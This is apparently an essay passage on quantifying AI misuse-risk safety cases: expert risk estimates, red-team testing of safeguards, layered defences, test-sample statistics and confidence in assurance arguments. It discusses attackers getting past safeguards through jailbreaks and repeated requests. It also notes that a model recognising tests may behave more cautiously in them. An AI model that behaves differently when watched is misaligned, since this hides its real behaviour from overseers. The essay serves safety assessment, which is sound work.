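The best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for the amateurs' fraudulent emails. An AI that could solve every task in the study's two benchmarks would raise the risk further. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

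Both humans and the language model gave answers for the ransomware scenario, and comparing them shows how uncertain these results are. They agreed quite well on probabilities, with an average difference of 6% and a maximum of 15%. On quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's answers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the inputs are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was in places more than ten times higher than the language model's. Eight of the nine scenarios relied on the language model, so most of the published results may be too low.

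The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range. The researchers measured the correlation between the two for each expert, and it ranged from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

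In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and spying by states, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The imaginary experts partly explained this by saying that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. When a range has a long upper tail, cutting off the tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. A developer could therefore lower its estimated risk simply by consulting overconfident experts, so a reviewer has good reason to check the ranges as well as the best guesses.

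Murray and colleagues offer their figures for comparing and prioritising risks, and advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Their models leave out improvements in defence and entirely new kinds of attack. The researchers also suspect that asking experts about average damage captures rare disasters poorly, which would be a serious weakness in a safety case about catastrophes.

### The successors in 2026

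More recent work has extended the method, but evidence is still scarce. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation to compare AI companies' thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They describe their cyberattack inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, to be replaced by expert estimates and incident data.

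Even the baseline, the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI, is uncertain. They put it at about $500 billion, based on a recent estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence, so it isn't directly comparable with the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. But a developer that used the FBI figure as its baseline would start about 30 times lower.

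When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a threshold and listed what was missing. This was the right decision, and a developer in the same position should do the same.

Other researchers are trying to make elicitation cheaper. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate panels of simulated experts. SaferAI had already used such a panel in its risk models, but the question of how to evaluate them needs to be settled before anyone uses one in a safety case. If one language model plays all five experts, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that their estimate is right.

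Researchers also haven't agreed on what form a risk model should take. Jackson and colleagues compare step-by-step scenarios with larger networks that link many causes and defences. The networks can represent dependencies that a simple step-by-step scenario leaves out, but they need many more probabilities, for which there is even less evidence. For a single well-defined threat, a developer would do better to start with a step-by-step scenario and add dependencies between steps where it has reason to expect them.

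### Adding the safeguard

All the estimates so far assume that attackers have full use of the model. SaferAI left out safeguards because determined users could still get past them in 2025, even on the most advanced models. Murray and colleagues say a later version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the invented example, this chance is the safeguard's failure probability, which may be at most 5%.

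To estimate that probability, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the effort testers need to get past the safeguards. A safeguard that skilled people can eventually get past may still make an attack take so long that most attackers give up. The model covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

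The developer pays a red team to get the protected model to answer a set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each member obtains and how long it takes. Account bans are awkward to test at the same time, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for other weaknesses. A second team therefore measures how much delay a ban causes, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.

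Clymer and colleagues convert effort into risk with this formula:

*yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the average harm from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f(t)* is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers.

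The developer applies the formula once with no model, once with the unprotected model and once with the protected one, changing only *p(t)*. If a novice needs 60 days to reach a certain chance of success with the unprotected model, and the safeguards add 120 days of work, the novice needs 180 days to reach the same chance with the protected model. The risk due to the model is the result for the protected model minus the result for no model.

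The invented example shows how to convert delay into a failure probability. Suppose that all ten attackers a year would spend 60 days on an attempt, but only one in 20 would spend 180, and that anyone who gives up before 180 days fails. The safeguard then fails against 5% of attempts, and the developer meets its target. If one in ten would spend 180 days, the residual risk is 0.2% a year, twice the tolerance, even though the red team's results are the same.

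The estimate therefore depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which red-team tests cannot measure. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts on the threat to estimate it. Their answers will be uncertain for the same reasons as in the studies above, so a reviewer should ask to see the result for much more patient attackers.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed and that the model affects risk only by saving attackers time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose cautious values. They call the formula a "toy model" whose inputs are highly uncertain.

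Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because people share the ways they find around the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard has a 5% chance each year of failing completely, for every attacker at once, rather than failing on a random 5% of attempts. The residual risk would still average 0.1% a year, but it would be the full 2% in one year out of 20 and zero in the others.

Clymer and colleagues simulate how long a developer would have to respond to such a failure if it noticed early. In their example, a method appears that lets anyone get the same answers as from the unprotected model. Novices still need time to prepare an attack, so the estimated risk takes about three months to pass the threshold. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. That three-month figure depends on the example's inputs, though, and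 the argument does not cover harms that someone could cause within days of getting the answers.

### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They might train the model to refuse harmful requests and run a separate filter over its answers. The chemical industry developed a method for such cases in the 1990s, called layers of protection analysis. Engineers take one cause and one consequence, list the safeguards between them, and multiply the chances that each one fails. They may count a safeguard only if it works independently of the others and someone can verify that it works.

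Suppose a developer in the invented example has two layers that each fail on 20% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together on 20% × 20%, or 4%, of attempts, which meets the 5% target.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It lets through 2% of attempts. The remaining failures, 18% for each layer, are independent and coincide on 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3.2%, of attempts. The two layers together now fail on about 5.2% of attempts, and the developer misses its target. The result gets worse as the shared part grows:

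| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Both layers fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4% |
| 10% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| All | 20% |

The developer misses the 5% target once about 8% of the failures are shared, and it would be hard to show that the true share is smaller. A third layer like the others, with the same common cause, would bring the combined figure down to about 2.6%, compared with 0.8% if all three were independent. Adding more such layers cannot bring the figure below the 2% due to the common cause.

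AI safeguards can easily fail for the same reason. A developer may build a filter from the same base model the filter is meant to protect, or train both on the same examples of harmful requests, so that a gap in the examples weakens both. Clymer and colleagues describe a set-up in which the developer adds each newly discovered jailbreak to the training data of both the model and the filters. This is sensible maintenance, but it makes both depend on the same list of known jailbreaks.

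Differences in attackers' skill have a similar effect even when the layers share no flaw. Suppose half of the attempts come from unskilled attackers, against whom each layer fails 5% of the time, and half from skilled ones, against whom each layer fails 35% of the time. Each layer still fails on 20% of attempts overall. But both layers fail on 0.25% of the unskilled attempts and about 12% of the skilled ones, which averages about 6%. The developer has missed its target again, and testing each layer separately would not have revealed this, because each test would have shown only the 20% failure rate.

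The best remedy is to test the layers together. In Clymer and colleagues' main test, the red team faces every safeguard except account bans at once, so the result already includes most shared failures and the developer doesn't have to multiply the layers' failure rates. A developer that has to test layers one at a time should measure how often the second layer fails on attempts that got past the first. In the example with a common cause, that figure is about 26% instead of 20%.

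### Whether the numbers are worth having

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that it presents guesses as measurements. Nobody knows how many people will make a serious attempt next year, and multiplying uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. Suppose each of four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the comparable range for the product is about a factor of nine in either direction. If all four inputs are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. Someone who reads "2% a year" in a summary may not realize how uncertain the figure is.

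Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific figures lets other experts find exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "moderate risk" does not. Clymer and colleagues say an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The pilot study supports Murray and colleagues' point. Once the experts had put numbers on the malware step, they could see that the two groups disagreed about what hacking exercises prove, which researchers can investigate.

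But an explicit guess may still be impossible to check. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with one step and roughly estimate the number of attempts from incident records, but they cannot check the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They also cannot measure some steps, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking a defended target. Jackson and colleagues add that even where a risk model can be compared with past attacks, sources disagree widely about the damage those attacks caused.

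The reply therefore justifies making the estimate, but a developer shouldn't treat the result as a measurement. It should publish every input with its range and source, and show how the total changes when the weakest inputs change. In the invented example, changing only the estimated number of persistent attackers could move the residual risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. The developer should report both figures so that reviewers know which input to question, because the first figure alone would give false precision.

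## What testing can prove about a safeguard

In the invented example, the developer needs a safeguard that fails on at most 5% of serious attempts. To check this, it can pay people to attack the safeguard and count how often they get through. The developer can easily calculate how much this count proves if the test attacks resemble real ones and the outcome of one attack does not affect the next. Both conditions are doubtful for AI systems.

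### A record without failures

A safeguard that fails on 5% of attempts will still stop ten attacks in a row about 60% of the time, so ten clean trials prove very little. It will stop 59 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. After 59 clean trials, either the safeguard fails on less than 5% of attempts or the developer got a lucky result that had less than a one in 20 chance of happening.

If every trial has the same chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is the value of *p* that solves this equation:

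*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. These are the exact numbers:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

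One failure makes the test much longer, because the developer then has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none. That total falls below 5% only after 93 trials. Two failures require 124 trials, and three require 153.

The 59-trial test often rejects good safeguards. One that fails on 1% of attempts, a fifth of the 5% target, has only a 55% chance of getting through every trial without a failure. If the developer instead plans 93 trials and allows one failure, the same safeguard passes 76% of the time. But the developer has to choose the rule before testing starts. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93, a safeguard with a 5% failure probability gets two chances to pass, and the chance of wrongly passing it rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

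Repairs cause a similar problem. When a nuclear protection system fails a test, engineers repair it and start a new sequence of trials, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They are right to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system. But each new sequence is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a safeguard fails on 5% of attempts, and its developer patches it after every failed test. If the patches achieve nothing, the safeguard has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five 59-trial tests. A reviewer should therefore ask how many tests came before the one in the safety case.

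### What the 95% means

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the safeguard meets its target, but that chance also depends on how common bad safeguards are.

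59 trials without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that a safeguard fails on less than 5% of attempts. If 90 of 100 safeguards fail on 6% of attempts and the other ten fail on 1%, about 2.6% of the first group and 55% of the second would pass this test. On average, about eight safeguards would pass, and two or three of them, or roughly 30%, would miss the 5% target.

To calculate the probability that a particular safeguard meets its target, the developer has to state how likely it thought that was before the test. Neither probability accounts for doubt about the rest of the safety argument.

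### Failures too rare to find by testing

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure equation to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

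That assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are common enough that the company could learn something useful about them from a few million miles.

Testing is even less practical for proving that aircraft software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for one failure. With ten copies, about as many as anyone can usually afford, the average wait would be 114,000 years.

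Butler and Finelli also showed that combining separately written programs does not reduce the testing required. Three such programs might vote on each output, with each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But to confirm that independence, engineers would have to show that joint failures are as rare as the target requires, which takes as much testing as before.

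Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for a time *t*₀ without failure. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*), so there are only even odds that it will last as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a further billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion failure-free hours. They objected to claims that anyone had shown that the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours was met, but they did not think the target itself unreasonable. By their account, it amounts to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

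To show directly that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1% a year, the AI developer in the example would need almost 3,000 years without one. It avoids this problem by testing only whether the safeguard stops individual attempts and relying on the risk estimate for the rest. The safeguard's target failure rate of 5% is modest, but if a more capable model required a rate of 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

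Automated attacks might make 30,000 trials practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. It had then become more important to ask whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each output was correct. An AI developer that runs thousands of automated attacks will usually need an automated grader too. If the grader misses one successful attack in five, 59 apparently clean trials support a limit of only about 6%, and the developer needs 74 to get back to 5%. If the grader cannot recognise a certain kind of harmful answer at all, more trials will not help detect it.

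Littlewood and Strigini thought that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. They complained that others had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Some engineers they respected rejected the use of probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful because it shows decision-makers what they are accepting. The same is true for AI, as long as developers publish the calculation even when the result is embarrassing.

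### Adding what the developer already believes

Before testing, a developer usually has some idea of how reliable a safeguard is, because it knows how it built the safeguard and how similar ones performed. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. When the tests produce few or no failures, the result also depends heavily on the shape of the prior distribution they chose.

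Conservative Bayesian inference, which safety researchers have developed since 2011, requires much less information from the assessor. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states only a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some goal *ε*. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test.

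For a clean record, the worst case is simple. The whole of *θ* sits exactly at the goal, because that is the worst failure rate that still meets it. The rest of the belief sits just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to establish, where a bad safeguard is hardest to tell from a good one. The probability that the failure rate is below *p* is then at least:

*θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]*

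In the invented example, say the developer is 50% sure before testing that its safeguard fails on no more than 1% of attempts, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails on less than 5%. A safeguard with a 1% failure probability has a 48.5% chance of surviving 72 trials, while one with a 5% failure probability has a 2.5% chance. As the developer began with even odds, its probability after 72 clean trials is at least 48.5 ÷ (48.5 + 2.5), or 95%. The number of trials changes a lot with the starting belief:

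| Prior belief that the safeguard fails on at most 1% of attempts | Clean trials to be 95% sure of less than 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 125 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 90% | 19 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to conclude that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while an assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. No number of miles without a death supports a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that it is.

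Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst case depends on the question. Suppose the developer with the 50% prior runs 59 clean trials, then asks how likely the safeguard is to stop all of the next ten attempts. The worst case puts the doubtful half of the developer's belief at a failure probability of about 3%, since such a safeguard could easily survive 59 trials and still fail later. The resulting probability of stopping all ten is about 87%. Reusing the worst case from the earlier question would give a higher figure, which would not be conservative.

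The method makes its inputs explicit, but someone still has to justify the 50% or the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the vehicle. Aviation has much of the knowledge needed to justify such confidence, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. The accidents involving software came from faulty requirements. Engineers achieved this record through code reviews, analysis and testing of software whose workings they understood.

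Nobody has that understanding of a large AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors have to fall back on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which they say deliver "very low confidence". They recommend surrounding the model with simpler guards that engineers can check thoroughly. Such checking would justify a stronger prior belief, but only if the guard really is simple. A filter that is also a large language model has the same problem as the model it protects. For most AI safeguards today, I expect an assessor would struggle to defend a prior much above 50%.

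### When a clean record lowers confidence

All the calculations so far assume that a clean trial raises confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao show that this can be false when the assessor has some doubt about whether the trials are independent. In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Clean trials raise the assessor's confidence at first, but lower it as more accumulate. A very long clean record could come from a reliable system, but it could also come from tests that are too easy or a checking procedure that overlooks failures.

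A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, a 45% chance that it fails on 5% of attempts, and a 5% chance that the safeguard is bad and the test is broken, so that every trial will look clean.

| Test result | Chance that the safeguard is good |
| --- | --- |
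| No trials yet | 50% |
| 59 trials, no failures | 79% |
| 70 trials, no failures | 80% |
| 299 trials, no failures | 33% |
| 93 trials, one failure | 91% |

A clean record never raises the developer's confidence above about 80%. By 299 trials, even a good safeguard would probably have failed at least once, so a broken test is the likelier explanation for a clean record. One failure in 93 trials leaves the developer more confident than any clean record could, because it proves that the test can detect failures. Salako and Zhao found the same thing in some of their scenarios.

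They also found that if the system might be perfect, confidence levels off instead of falling. For an assessor who starts out 70% sure that the system is perfect and sees a 10% chance that outcomes are linked, it levels off at about 88%. This helps with a small nuclear shutdown program, but hardly anyone would claim that an AI safeguard might be perfect.

A developer can reduce this doubt with little extra work. It can run the same attacks with the safeguard switched off to confirm that they would otherwise succeed, and mix a few harmful answers into the set being graded to see whether the grader catches them.

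### Test attacks and real attacks

The equations hold only if the trials are random draws from the conditions the safeguard will meet. Salako and Zhao say a test case should come up in testing with the same probability as in real operation. Engineers can come close to this for a reactor shutdown system, because they know how a reactor behaves. But people attacking an AI model look for whatever the testers missed, and once one finds a method, others copy it, so the mix of attacks next month may have little in common with the mix in the test.

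Even the number of trials is open to dispute. A red team might send 60 prompts that are ten variations on each of six ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team has run only six trials, and the upper limit is 39% instead of 5%. The true limit will usually lie between the two. A safety case that reports thousands of automated prompts should therefore include the number of distinct methods they represent.

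The 5% target applies to a whole attempt, meaning everything that one determined attacker does, rather than to a single prompt. If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, someone who sends 1,000 independent prompts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers in the example spend at least 60 days on an attempt, so 59 realistic trials would take the developer almost ten years of work. The time required may be the most serious practical obstacle to the method, and it explains why Clymer and colleagues measure the time and effort that red teamers need instead of counting successes and failures.

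Testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do, because they have less skill or patience than the best attackers or stop after one refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many requests a model nearly always refuses have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, so someone who repeats the request often enough can get one. A tester who records one answer per request will count most of these as successes for the safeguard. The developer won't know what fraction of the weaknesses real attackers would find has turned up in testing. If it were half, the developer would have to show a measured failure rate below 2.5% instead of 5%, which takes 119 trials without a failure instead of 59.

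A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may also behave more cautiously in the test. This matters most for refusal training, where the model is itself the safeguard. If the model recognises half of the 59 attacks as tests and refuses them for that reason, the developer has about 30 informative trials, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. If it does so for all 59, the developer learns nothing about attacks the model would not recognise as tests. Adding more tests of the same kind does not help, but making them look more like real use might, for instance by basing them on conversations from the developer's own service.

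Finally, the system may change after it is tested. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate for cars only as a first approximation, because companies update the software during testing. AI models and their safeguards also change after release, and test results from an earlier version are evidence about the new one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the best case, in which the new product is exactly like the old ones and the observer has no other information. After *n* successes in *n* tries, the chance of another is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If five earlier versions of a safeguard all met the target, the next has a 6/7 chance of meeting it, or about 86%. That is well short of 95%, and Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula's assumptions were probably optimistic.

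### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Because direct testing soon becomes impractical for rare failures, engineers have tried to predict them from more common ones. An old method is to track how a program's reliability improves as programmers fix it, then extrapolate the trend. AI developers similarly patch one jailbreak after another.

Repeatedly testing and repairing a program improves its reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military-style command and control system that programmers repaired after every failure. By the 40th failure, the average time to the next one was about 1/22 of the total testing time so far, and by the 130th it was 1/70. The faults that show up most often get repaired first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused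 an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions. To reach one failure in a billion hours, programmers would have to remove about 17 faults, and finding the last would take 42 years even if they tested at 1,000 times normal speed.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, took a different approach that uses near misses. If someone submits the same request to a model many times, some fraction of the answers will be harmful, and this fraction is the request's "elicitation probability". A small test may produce no harmful answers and still include requests with probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000. The researchers use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

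The prediction rests on a regularity from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums. If *p(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, then −log *p(n)* falls as a power of *n*. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p(n)* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*, one request in 10,000 will exceed 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%. A developer that tested each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures from the worst of them.

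To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities for two 2024 Claude models and their base models. They then fitted the trend to the ten highest values in samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and used it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

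These are good results for such a difficult problem, but a forecast that is too low a third of the time cannot serve as a 95% upper limit. The fit depends on ten requests, so a slightly different sample can change it. For most of the experiments, the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but only approximates a useful answer. They also assumed that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt. The method therefore addresses the gap in scale between a test and a year of real traffic, but not the problem of clever attackers. A developer could still use it as a warning, because a high forecast for a year of traffic means that a clean record on 1,000 requests is not reassuring.

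## How much confidence the whole argument deserves

Testing gives a developer evidence about one claim in a safety case, such as how often a safeguard fails. The case also depends on claims that no test can settle, such as that the list of threats is complete or that managers would withdraw a dangerous model. Someone has to judge how strongly all these claims together support the conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced one of the most developed methods for doing this. The method is meant to counteract confirmation bias by making developers search for reasons their case might be wrong, and it leaves probabilities until last.

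### Checking the argument before adding numbers

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber misuse. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on the developer to notice new kinds and respond. Barrett and colleagues filled in part of that response with hypothetical details. They claimed that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within the next five, and the model would go offline within one more, for a total of seven days.

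The first stage is to check the logic. The three periods add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to write down such a condition as a "side-claim". With it, the conclusion follows by deduction, so a reviewer who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The evidence needs side-claims too. A successful rehearsal of the shutdown supports the claim about taking the model offline only if the rehearsal resembled a real emergency.

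In the second stage, assessors weigh each piece of evidence. They may be very confident in a claim after seeing the evidence only because they were confident before, so they measure how much the evidence changed their confidence. One measure is the difference *P(C|E) − P(C)*, where *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence. Another is the logarithm of *P(E|C) ÷ P(E|not C)*, which shows how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. If a good safeguard passes a test 98% of the time and a bad one passes it 90% of the time, a pass is weak evidence. A second piece of evidence adds most when assessors who know the first would be surprised to see the second unless the claim were true. Monitoring criminals' chat groups as well as companies' security reports adds little if both reveal the same attacks.

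The next step is to search for three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. Barrett and colleagues raised two defeaters against their own argument: new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the model online. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

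Some doubts will remain, and the fourth stage is to decide whether they are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat a doubt as significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern by itself. The developer has to remove or reduce any such doubt. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but can add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a tool that checks software might be fine, but not 100.

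Barrett and colleagues got stuck at this stage. To accept the doubt about monitoring, they had to estimate how likely the developer was to miss a new kind of attack and how much harm it would do, but nobody can estimate the harm from an attack they haven't imagined. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from damage whatever its cause. For a quantified safety case, that replaces one estimation problem with another, because the developer would then have to estimate how well its resilience works.

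### Two ways to combine doubts

Only after these four stages does anyone attach probabilities. Suppose a conclusion holds as long as *n* components are all true, and the assessor's confidence in them is *c₁*, *c₂* and so on up to *cₙ*. If the components are independent, the assessor can multiply:

*confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ*

This is the product rule. The other rule works with doubts, where the doubt about a component is *d = 1 − c*. The argument fails only if at least one component is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts cases where two happen together twice. Therefore:

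*total doubt ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ*

One minus the sum is the minimum confidence the assessor can have. If the sum exceeds one, the rule guarantees nothing, and the assessor records the minimum as zero.

If two components each deserve 90% confidence, the product rule gives 81% for the whole argument and the sum-of-doubts rule gives at least 80%. The true figure is 80% if the two can never be false together, and 90% if they are always false together. The sum-of-doubts rule is therefore exact when the doubts exclude one another, and it gives a valid lower limit whether or not they are independent. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent.

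An argument of this kind fails if any component is false, whereas layered safeguards can still work when one layer fails. For a given level of confidence in each component, the whole argument is therefore more likely to hold if the components tend to be wrong together rather than separately. This is why the product rule, which multiplies the confidence in each component, is often too pessimistic. It is too optimistic when the truth of one component makes another less likely to be true.

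After 72 clean trials, the developer in the invented example was 95% sure that its safeguard fails on less than 5% of attempts, assuming that the test was sound. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the test attacks resembled real ones, 98% confident in the grader and 97% confident that the safeguard hasn't changed since. The doubts of 5%, 10%, 2% and 3% add up to 20%, so the developer can be at least 80% confident in the claim. The product rule gives 81%. Running more trials could remove at most five points of the doubt, while the realism of the attacks accounts for ten.

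### Seven components of a cyber case

Barrett and colleagues' argument about the seven days has seven components, and they assumed these values for illustration:

| Part of the argument | Confidence in the claim, given its evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
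| The model goes offline within one day | 80% | 70% |
| The steps follow without delay | – | 80% |

Multiplying the confidence in all seven components gives about 17%, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. The inputs are made up, so neither figure applies to a real developer, but the calculation shows how quickly confidence falls as components are combined. No component is below 60%, and most people would probably call an argument with these values moderately convincing.

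They then asked how confident the assessor must be in each component to reach 95% overall. If all seven confidence levels are equal, the product rule gives *c⁷ = 0.95* and the sum-of-doubts rule gives *7(1 − c) = 0.05*. Both yield about 99.3%. The rules agree because small doubts rarely coincide, so adding them counts very little twice.

A full safety case has many more components. With 100 equal ones, each would need about 99.95% confidence for the whole case to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach when a claim predicts what people will do, such as whether executives will follow a procedure that costs them money. They add that 95% overall may well be too low for a dangerous system. In their paper on AI assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and warn that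 the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up to that level.

Both rules also seem to put thorough developers at a disadvantage. A developer that replaces one vague claim with ten precise ones has ten doubts to add up, and may end with a lower confidence figure than a careless rival. Bloomfield and Rushby once suggested raising the result by hand to reward smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases hard to compare. I would instead question the original estimate. If the doubts about the ten precise claims total 20%, 95% confidence in the vague claim was probably too high.

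The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett and colleagues assumed that refuting the defeater about unnoticed attacks would raise the first figure in the table from 60% to 85%. Overall confidence would then rise from 17% to 25%. Refuting the defeater about managers would raise confidence in the shutdown claim from 80% to 90%, but overall confidence to only 20%. Monitoring is therefore the better place to start if the two take similar effort. This conclusion would hold even with fairly large errors in the other inputs, because they multiply both results equally.

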